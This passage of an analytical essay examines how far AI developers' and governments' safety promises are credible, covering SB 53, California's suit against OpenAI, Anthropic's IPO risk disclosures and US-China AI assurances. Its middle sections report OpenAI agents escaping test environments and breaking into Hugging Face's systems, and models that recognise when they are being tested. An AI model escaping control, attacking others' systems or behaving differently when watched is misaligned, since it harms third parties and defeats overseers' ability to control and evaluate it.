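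OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It conceded that its framework was "ambiguous" on this and said it had clarified its intention in the system card. Based on indirect tests and the judgement of its own experts, it believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked such autonomy, but it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already ranked first in the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, said he did not find the framework's wording ambiguous.

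OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and measured whether it applied, but a court could interpret it independently. Judges often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but it is unclear whether they would treat a safety framework the same way. If they did, developers would have a strong reason to write clearly.

The law had some effect even without a court case. OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". Claiming to follow a voluntary pledge carries little risk, but SB 53 forbids misleading statements about compliance, so OpenAI could be fined if its statement was unreasonable.

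The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. It sued OpenAI nine months later, but over the attack on Hugging Face.

### California's lawsuit and the federal inquiry

The Hugging Face attack exposed a possible gap in SB 53. The law requires developers to report a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to defeat its developer's safety controls. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems but injured nobody, so whether the law covered the attack is debatable. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that in August OpenAI asked the state to require monitoring for this kind of incident during training and testing.

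California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation in September and sued OpenAI on 16 November (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). He based the case on the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law.

OpenAI's assurances are central to the case. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It also alleges that, for weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped and were misusing other people's systems, and that the company broke its own internal policies.

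No court has ruled on these allegations. In CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, a company spokesperson replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major developer has found. Other developers' break-ins support the claim that the problem is shared. But a shared problem would not excuse OpenAI if it had described its own monitoring inaccurately.

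OpenAI could also argue that it believed what it said, but that defence would be weaker here than in a fraud case. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a statement can count as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public, whatever the speaker intended. Because a company could be liable for an honest mistake, it has a reason to check that its sandbox is secure before saying so.

California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. Small penalties can add up when a company has repeated a statement many times. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations.

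The investigation has already produced information missing from OpenAI's public statements. The complaint says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK cautions that these were cases the company reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The number is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests OpenAI ran and how serious each case was, and the attorney general says the company has refused to supply such details.

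An official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the agency was also investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC can act against a deceptive claim wherever a company makes it, including in a blog post. It usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can obtain an order against the company and seek large penalties if the company breaks that order. Facebook settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises without a fine in 2011, and paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating the resulting order.

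### What Anthropic told investors

Companies have more to lose from a false statement in a prospectus. Investors who bought the shares can sue over a material falsehood or a misleading omission, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If a company sold $10 billion of shares and the price fell by a fifth when the truth came out, it could owe investors $2 billion.

The rules encourage caution from the start. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus, it gave no price or number of shares and said it was not offering to sell any. Anthropic is much more guarded about safety in the prospectus than in what it tells the public.

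| Subject | What Anthropic has said to the public | What it told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | It conducts "thorough testing to identify potential risks" before releasing a model | It may not discover some capabilities until a released model has caused a significant safety incident |
| Models that recognise tests | One of its risk assessments claims an "inability to undermine the alignment assessment" | This awareness "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety" |
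| Remaining risk | Its September system cards rate the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models as "low" | It cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate |
| Pace of development | Amodei's September essay called on the industry to slow down | AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models" |

The investor statements on testing come from *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026), and the statement on pace comes from Boston 25 News. Anthropic describes its "thorough testing" in a public list of its safety practices.

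The statements in these pairs do not flatly contradict each other. A company can test thoroughly and still miss things, and "low" is not a guarantee. In the same risk assessment that says the model could not undermine its tests, Anthropic also discusses whether the model recognises when it is being tested. It acknowledges the problem there and argues that it is manageable, whereas the prospectus describes the limitation without that conclusion. Readers who saw only the public versions would probably have been more confident than the company's lawyers were willing to be in the prospectus.

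The fourth subject shows a conflict of interest more than a difference in tone. According to Wang and Soni, Anthropic told investors that it earns more when it releases new models, and that it has to release them in a "continuous and overlapping cadence" to keep up with the leading developers. This doesn't contradict Amodei's call for a slowdown, because he had asked the whole industry to slow down. But Anthropic had told investors why slowing down alone would be expensive.

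A company that is legally liable for what it says still wants to please its audience, and the prospectus also contains reassurance. It mentions strict guardrails and programmes that limit access to trusted users, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Anthropic says in one place that the returns on its safety spending are unclear, and in another that it believes the market will reward safe AI. thezvi thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal company as possible.

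### Why a long list of risks can say little

A company can lose a lawsuit for omitting a risk from its prospectus but is very unlikely to lose one for listing too many, so its lawyers list almost everything. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a developer has a serious unsolved safety problem. If 95 percent of developers with such a problem would print a given warning, and so would 90 percent of those without one, reading the warning should raise the investor's estimate only to about 21 percent.

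Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* shows how predictable such warnings are. Before Anthropic's risk factors were public, Semafor's journalists wrote mock ones, beginning with a warning that there was no guarantee the company's products would not cause civilisation to collapse. They needed no inside knowledge to write this, so investors learn almost nothing about the company's own models from a similar sentence in a real filing.

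Specific warnings are more useful. CBS News quotes Anthropic's warning that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed what any single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", could cover. Readers can ask insurers whether this is true, and can infer from the warning that victims might not be fully compensated.

Courts have also limited how far companies can present harms that have already happened as mere possibilities. In 2023 a federal appeals court let investors pursue a claim that Facebook had done this with the misuse of its users' data. Anthropic cited its recent cybersecurity incidents as an example of how autonomous AI can go wrong, which is more informative than a warning that such incidents might occur.

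### Assurances too vague to sue over

A company can also reduce its legal exposure by keeping its reassurances vague. American courts use the term "puffery" for praise or general assurances too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Investors cannot recover losses over puffery, even if the company did not live up to it.

In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), investors sued the health insurer Cigna after regulators found serious failings and temporarily barred it from enrolling new customers in some of its Medicare plans. The company had written that it had policies and procedures to comply with the rules, and its code of ethics had stressed integrity. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal. It called the statements in the code a "textbook example" of puffery and found the statements about compliance too generic for investors to rely on.

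The mining company Massey Energy had been more specific, telling investors that safety came first and that its accident rate was better than the industry average. After an explosion at its Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 workers in April 2010, investors sued, alleging that the company's accident figures were false. In 2012 a federal judge refused to dismiss the case, which later settled for $265 million.

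The puffery doctrine resembles the theory of cheap talk, since a statement that any company would make gives listeners no reason to change their minds. By this standard, "we take safety seriously" is probably uninformative and worthless in court. A statement that a company watches every test run, or that its agents cannot reach the internet, is easier to prove false and therefore more believable.

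It also means that a company's lawyers have a reason to replace the second kind of statement with the first.

### When the law makes companies promise less

A heavier penalty can make promises less informative, as a worked example shows. Suppose a precise safety promise is worth 30 to a developer, while a vague one is worth 10 and can never lead to a fine. Unexpected events force a careful developer to break one in four of its precise promises, while a careless developer breaks nine in ten. The example leaves out the cost of keeping promises.

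| Penalty for breaking a precise promise | Careful developer's average gain from a precise promise | Careless developer's average gain | What they choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.5 | 21 | Both make the precise promise |
| 50 | 17.5 | Loses 15 | Only the careful developer makes it |
| 100 | 5 | Loses 60 | Both make the vague promise |

The penalty of 50 works best because only the careful developer will then make a specific promise. At 100, even the careful developer prefers to be vague, and the public loses a promise that the company would have kept three times in four. A heavier penalty did no harm to the careful developer in the earlier example of tying hands because that developer never broke its word, but real developers cannot be sure they will always keep theirs.

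Anthropic has dealt with this by separating its legal promises from its voluntary ones. In December 2025 it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53. It kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it considers best practice, which may go beyond the law or differ from it. This lets Anthropic try ambitious commitments without risking a fine each time one proves unworkable. But SB 53 does not directly oblige the company to follow the document that contains its best-known promises.

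The separation also makes it unlikely that SB 53 led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause. The company dropped the promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect, but by then it already had a different document that was enforceable under the law.

Zhu found that Anthropic's compliance framework has an itemised changelog describing four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. Anthropic also promises in the framework, in almost the same words as the law, to justify any material update within 30 days. However, it has removed the three earlier versions from the site that hosts the document, so readers can see what the company says it changed but can't compare the texts.

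Disclosure carries a similar risk. Bonta uses OpenAI's own reports as evidence in his complaint, including the company's finding that more capable models are harder to supervise, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If publishing such research makes a company easier to sue, its lawyers may advise it to publish less.

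Lawmakers can limit this retreat by requiring specific statements, so that a company cannot avoid liability by being vague. The European Code partly does this by making signatories define measurable risk levels. SB 53 requires developers to describe their thresholds but lets them decide how precise to be. California could also require companies to keep every old version of a framework online, which would cost them almost nothing and let outsiders see whether the promises became vaguer after fines began.

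## Assurances to rival states, and deterrence

No court can force the United States or China to keep a promise to the other, or fine either for breaking one. Each government still needs the other to believe some of its promises, including the ones that go with its threats.

### Why a threat needs an assurance

Deterrence means using a threat to stop somebody from doing something. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that "One more step and I shoot" works only with the unspoken assurance "And if you stop I won't". A person who expects to be shot either way has no reason to stop. *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) argues that scholars have neglected the assurance, and that powerful states find it especially hard to give.

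Suppose a state would lose 20 by complying with a demand and 100 if attacked. A moderately strong rival would be 60 percent likely to attack if the state refused and 10 percent likely if it complied. The state would lose 60 on average by refusing and 30 by complying, so it complies. A much stronger rival, which has less to fear from a war, would be 95 percent likely to attack after a refusal but also 80 percent likely after compliance, because it could easily return to take more. The state would now lose 95 on average by refusing and 100 by complying, so it refuses, even though the threat is more credible. *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don’t*, an article on coercion, calls the general problem the assurance dilemma.

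Saddam Hussein would have had little reason to meet American demands in 2002 if he expected the United States to overthrow him anyway. Libya's ruler, Muammar Gaddafi, gave up his nuclear programme after 2003, having asked for and received assurances that the United States would not seek to remove him. In 2011 the United States took military action against his regime, and other governments may remember this when it offers them assurances.

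Cebul and his co-authors tested their theory in March 2018 on 1,028 Americans, who read about a future China demanding sovereignty over islands that Japan administers. They randomly varied which country was militarily stronger in the region and whether China had kept an earlier deal with Vietnam. When China was stronger, participants found its threats more credible and its assurances less credible. They believed its assurances more if it had kept the deal. They were also more willing to give in when they believed both the threat and the assurance. The participants were ordinary Americans considering an imaginary dispute, so the results are only a rough guide to how a government would judge a promise about AI.

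According to *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, a state needs to offer assurances only when war would result without them. Some researchers fear that powerful AI could create that situation.

### A promise not to use AI against a rival's survival

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Liam Patell and Oliver Guest consider a future in which the United States develops AI that outperforms people at most mental work, well before anyone else does. A rival might fear that the United States could then destroy it as an independent state without risking serious retaliation, and might attack first to prevent this, even at the risk of nuclear war. An American threat to retaliate would do little to deter a government that expected the United States to destroy it anyway.

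Patell and Guest therefore ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use such an advantage to threaten a rival's survival. They don't claim the advantage is possible, and they note that experts disagree widely about how likely a preventive war is. Their model has two players and three steps. The numbers below are illustrative.

1. The United States is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It decides whether to promise restraint, and how much it would lose by breaking the promise.
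2. The rival hears the promise, or the silence, and decides whether to attack. A war would cost each side 30.
3. If there was no attack, the United States gets powerful AI and decides whether to dominate the rival. Domination would be worth 60 to an aggressive United States and nothing to a restrained one, and it would cost the rival 100. If the United States holds back, neither side gains or loses.

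The rival has to reason backwards from the last step. If breaking the promise would cost the United States 70, even an aggressive government would lose 10 by dominating the rival, so it would keep its word. The rival can foresee this and has no reason to attack. If breaking the promise would cost only 40, an aggressive government would come out 20 ahead by breaking it. The promise therefore protects the rival in every case only if

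cost of breaking the promise ≥ gain from domination to the most aggressive type

A restrained United States and an aggressive one would both make the promise, because silence would bring an attack. The rival therefore can't tell from the promise which type it faces. It is safe because the penalty for breaking the promise would make even an aggressive government keep it, much as a large enough penalty could make a careless developer keep a conditional safety promise.

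In one variation, the promise does reveal whether a government is aggressive. Suppose an aggressive government thinks it would lose 40 by leaving its advantage unused, perhaps because the rival would catch up and threaten it. If it would lose 100 by breaking the promise, it prefers an immediate war, in which it would lose only 30. It therefore stays silent, and the rival learns from this that the government is aggressive and attacks.

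Of the four costly signals described earlier, tying hands can work in this model but sunk costs cannot. An aggressive United States would pay up to 90 in advance to avoid the war, because avoiding it would save 30 and allow a gain of 60 from domination. A restrained United States would pay at most 30. Any payment large enough to deter the aggressive type would therefore also deter the restrained type. In Spence's job-market model, by contrast, more productive applicants were willing to buy more education.

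### What happens when power or intentions change

Patell and Guest identify two obstacles to such a promise. One, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country with powerful AI. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it, and other states might no longer be able to punish the United States. In the example, if the gain from domination turned out to be 600, a penalty of 70 would not stop an aggressive government. Investors in 2012 could see that the European Central Bank had a lasting reason to keep its promise, but a rival might doubt that a dominant America would still care about its reputation.

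The United States could place American assets with a third party, which would keep them if Washington broke its word. Money might matter less in a much richer economy, so Patell and Guest suggest assets that AI could not make more plentiful, such as treasured historical artefacts. They also suggest housing a large number of AI chips in a country that the United States does not control. American companies could use the chips remotely, and the host could seize or destroy them after a breach. Patell and Guest think Washington is very unlikely to accept such an arrangement today, and an aggressive United States might take the assets back by force.

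Their other obstacle is the type shift problem. A restrained government may lose an election, or its leaders may become more aggressive as domination comes within reach. In the model, the rival holds back only if

probability that the United States turns aggressive ≤ cost of war ÷ cost of domination

With the numbers above, the limit is 30 percent. If each presidential election had a 10 percent chance of producing a government that became and stayed aggressive, the risk would reach 27 percent after three elections and 34 percent after four.

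This calculation assumes that an aggressive government would break the promise. But a penalty of 70 would deter a government that became aggressive later as well as one that was aggressive from the start. A change of intentions is therefore most dangerous if the penalty was too small all along, or if a later government values domination more than anyone had allowed for.

### Why a rival's doubts help

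So far the rival has been certain that the United States will get a decisive advantage. Real governments might doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States will get it, or that the United States would use it to destroy them. Suppose a rival puts the probabilities of these three things at 80, 70 and 60 percent. Its combined risk of being destroyed is then about 34 percent, which makes waiting slightly worse than a war that is 30 percent as bad as being destroyed. An assurance that lowers only the third probability, from 60 to 50 percent, brings the combined risk down to 28 percent, and the rival prefers to wait. If the rival had been certain of the first two, the assurance would have had to lower the third to 30 percent.

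The promise may also need to last only until the rival catches up, in which case several modest measures together could be enough. Patell and Guest suggest appointing officials with a record of restraint, giving Congress more say over first strikes, and writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how AI models should behave. Some measures could backfire. New rules on secret AI weapons, for example, might reassure a rival about how America would use them but also suggest that America expected to have them soon.

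### Taking the option away

The United States could still break a promise backed by a costly signal, though it would suffer consequences for doing so. A foreclosure guarantee would make breaking the promise impossible, so the rival would not have to worry about how tempting it was to break or what the next president thought. For example, the United States might build weapons that can fire only after an enemy attack, or AI systems that lack the abilities needed for domination or always refuse to help with it.

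Nobody knows how to do this reliably. Users can already get AI models to do things their developers tried to prevent. A model that refused to help dominate a rival might still contribute to research that produced a dangerous weapon, or help build a successor that didn't refuse. The rival would also have to be sure that America had no secret AI systems, which might require monitoring American data centres. Inspections thorough enough to satisfy the rival could teach it how to build more capable AI.

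Narrow guarantees look more practical than broad ones. A missile that disables itself on entering a rival's airspace needs only its location data. But a weapon that may fire only in response to an attack has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both its owner and its enemies would have reasons to feed it false data.

### The case against trusting any such promise

Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja wrote in 2025 that "states cannot trust that rivals won't use ASI [artificial superintelligence] against them". They prefer deterrence, in which each country threatens to sabotage any rival project that comes close to giving its owner control over other countries. Patell and Guest object that Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss trust without considering whether a state could deliberately build it.

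*Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) gives more general reasons to doubt states' assurances. A rising state with hostile aims has an incentive to act friendly until it is strong enough to stop. A state with peaceful aims may hesitate to make a convincing gesture, such as giving up weapons, because that would leave it vulnerable if the other side turned out to be hostile. Observers may also misjudge what a friendly act was about, and so how much it reveals. Yoder thinks reassurance is harder than making a credible threat, but doesn't go as far as the theorists who conclude that it is effectively impossible.

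Deterrence by sabotage, the sceptics' alternative, also needs assurances. A country has little reason to halt its AI project if it expects its rival to sabotage the project anyway, or to carry on and build the same thing. However, a promise to leave a halted project alone is easier to test than a promise about how a future superpower will behave.

### What Washington and Beijing have said

When they met in Peru in November 2024, President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments published the statement afterward. Neither government can inspect the other's command systems to check this, but the statement is believable because neither wants a computer error to start a nuclear war. A hostile government would share that interest and agree as readily as a friendly one, so the statement is little evidence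 of either country's intentions toward the other.

Two years later, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. This agreement covers far more than nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included it. Without a text, nobody can say what counts as being involved. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to act faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. Commanders would still be involved even if they approved every recommendation within seconds.

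The US and Chinese governments have put more in writing about talks and warnings. They agreed in May 2026 to discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's visit to Washington that September, each government published its own account of a further agreement, and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both accounts.

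| | White House, 25 September | Chinese government, 26 September |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits related to SI | Risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next meeting | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Communication channel | For SI incidents | For AI incidents |

The difference in names matters less than it seems, because "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. China's foreign ministry said it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, but kept using its own. Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue* reports that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng had already held a first session.

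Bessent has said that future US-China talks could cover uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*). In a November speech, he described the AI channel as a way for the two countries to warn each other promptly about serious incidents, and said the governments were still setting it up (Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026)). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (Report's *США и Китай создают прямой канал связи по вопросам искусственного интеллекта* (2026)).

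The September statements commit the governments to talk and to set up the channel. They don't define an incident, set a deadline for warnings, or contain any promise about how either country will use AI against the other. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes that the two sides agree on definitions and notification procedures and review incidents together, which would make a breach easier to recognise.

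Governments can let talks on AI lapse without much penalty. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, points out that China and the United States held no official talks on AI for more than two years after a meeting in May 2024. Such talks would be much better evidence of good faith if one government used them to report an embarrassing accident that the other could not have discovered on its own.

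### How mixed messages affect a rival

On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News (September 2026). Three days later he signed the Accord on safety controls with six companies and, the same day, vowed never to "stifle" AI. In Shenzhen in November he called the technology "almost completely good" but added, "We have to be careful".

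These statements are compatible, since a government can develop AI quickly and still intend never to use it against a rival's survival. But speed also affects the rival's calculation. In the earlier example, an assurance reduced the combined risk from 34 to 28 percent, just enough to prevent an attack. If the rival then hears, and believes, that there will be no brakes, it may raise its estimate of the chance that America will get the advantage from 70 to 80 percent. The combined risk then rises to 32 percent, and an attack again looks better than waiting, even though the rival still believes the assurance. Real governments are presumably much further from war, but their estimates can move in the same way.

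A rival also has to work out who the statement was for. Trump may have been speaking mainly to American companies and voters. If a restrained president would be as likely as an aggressive one to promise them not to slow AI development, the promise is not evidence of hostile intent. Similarly, the announcement of a dialogue should not reassure a rival if the president would have made it whatever his plans.

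American foreign policy has increasingly embraced unpredictability, according to a talk at the American Academy in Berlin (June 2026). Unpredictability can strengthen a threat, because even a small chance of a terrible response may deter a rival, but it weakens an assurance, which works only if the rival thinks an attack is unlikely. When statements conflict, a rival learns more from actions. American chip policy also gives China mixed evidence, since Washington restricts exports of advanced chips but has allowed some sales under licence.

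### When claims about security deter thieves

When AI developers describe how well they protect their model weights, they also address foreign governments, whether or not they mean to. A claim of strong security is meant to deter theft by convincing would-be thieves that they would fail. It needs no accompanying assurance, because the security measures don't threaten anyone who doesn't try to steal the weights.

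Suppose a criminal group thinks stolen weights would be worth 500 and an attempt to steal them would cost 20. An attempt would succeed 2 percent of the time against strong security and 20 percent of the time against weak security. If the group thinks strong and weak security are equally likely, the expected return is 55, so it attacks. If the developer can convince the group that the security is strong, the expected return falls to 10, which is less than the cost, and the group looks for another target. But a state that valued the weights at 5,000 would expect a return of 100 from the same attempt, so it would attack even if it completely believed the developer.

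Anthropic's policy fits this pattern. It commits the company to security against criminals and terrorists but only recommends security against state-backed thieves. An intelligence service that reads the policy learns that Anthropic does not promise to keep it out. This candour is useful to the public, and a capable service could probably have guessed most of it anyway.

Thieves who doubt a developer's security claim may test it. If the criminal group can spend 1 on a probe that shows whether the security is weak, and attack only if it is, its average gain is 39, compared with 35 for attacking blindly. Probing is worthwhile unless the group thinks the chance of weak security is below about 1 percent, so a boast that a careless developer could also make will not prevent a probe. Probing becomes less attractive if the developer is likely to detect it and the police can act.

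A boast can also attract people who want to disprove it. The software company Oracle began advertising its products as "unbreakable" in 2001. It later said attempts to break into its website had risen about tenfold, and the security researcher David Litchfield soon published flaws in its software. The episode doesn't show that more attacks succeeded, and Oracle's customers benefited if it fixed the flaws.

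There is better evidence that protection deters when it has a record of working. In a 1998 paper, the economists Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt found that car theft fell sharply in cities where more owners had installed LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps police find stolen cars. Thieves could not tell which cars had the device, so it also protected cars without it. By analogy, an AI developer might deter thieves by showing that it catches intruders while keeping the details of its monitoring secret. But foreign intelligence officers, unlike car thieves, usually do not face arrest.

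No public study appears to have measured whether AI developers' security claims affect attackers. The lack of known thefts of leading models is weak evidence that the claims deter theft, because thieves may have stayed away for other reasons, failed, or succeeded without anyone noticing or telling the public. In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details of its technology from employees' discussions. The public learned of this more than a year later, from the New York Times. Developers could make their claims more informative by letting independent specialists try to steal a model's weights and publish whether they succeeded, without describing their methods.

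Better security might also alarm a rival state. A government that expects to steal American models can regard an American lead as temporary. If it decides it can no longer steal them, the lead looks more lasting, and the government has more reason to want an assurance about how the United States will use that lead.
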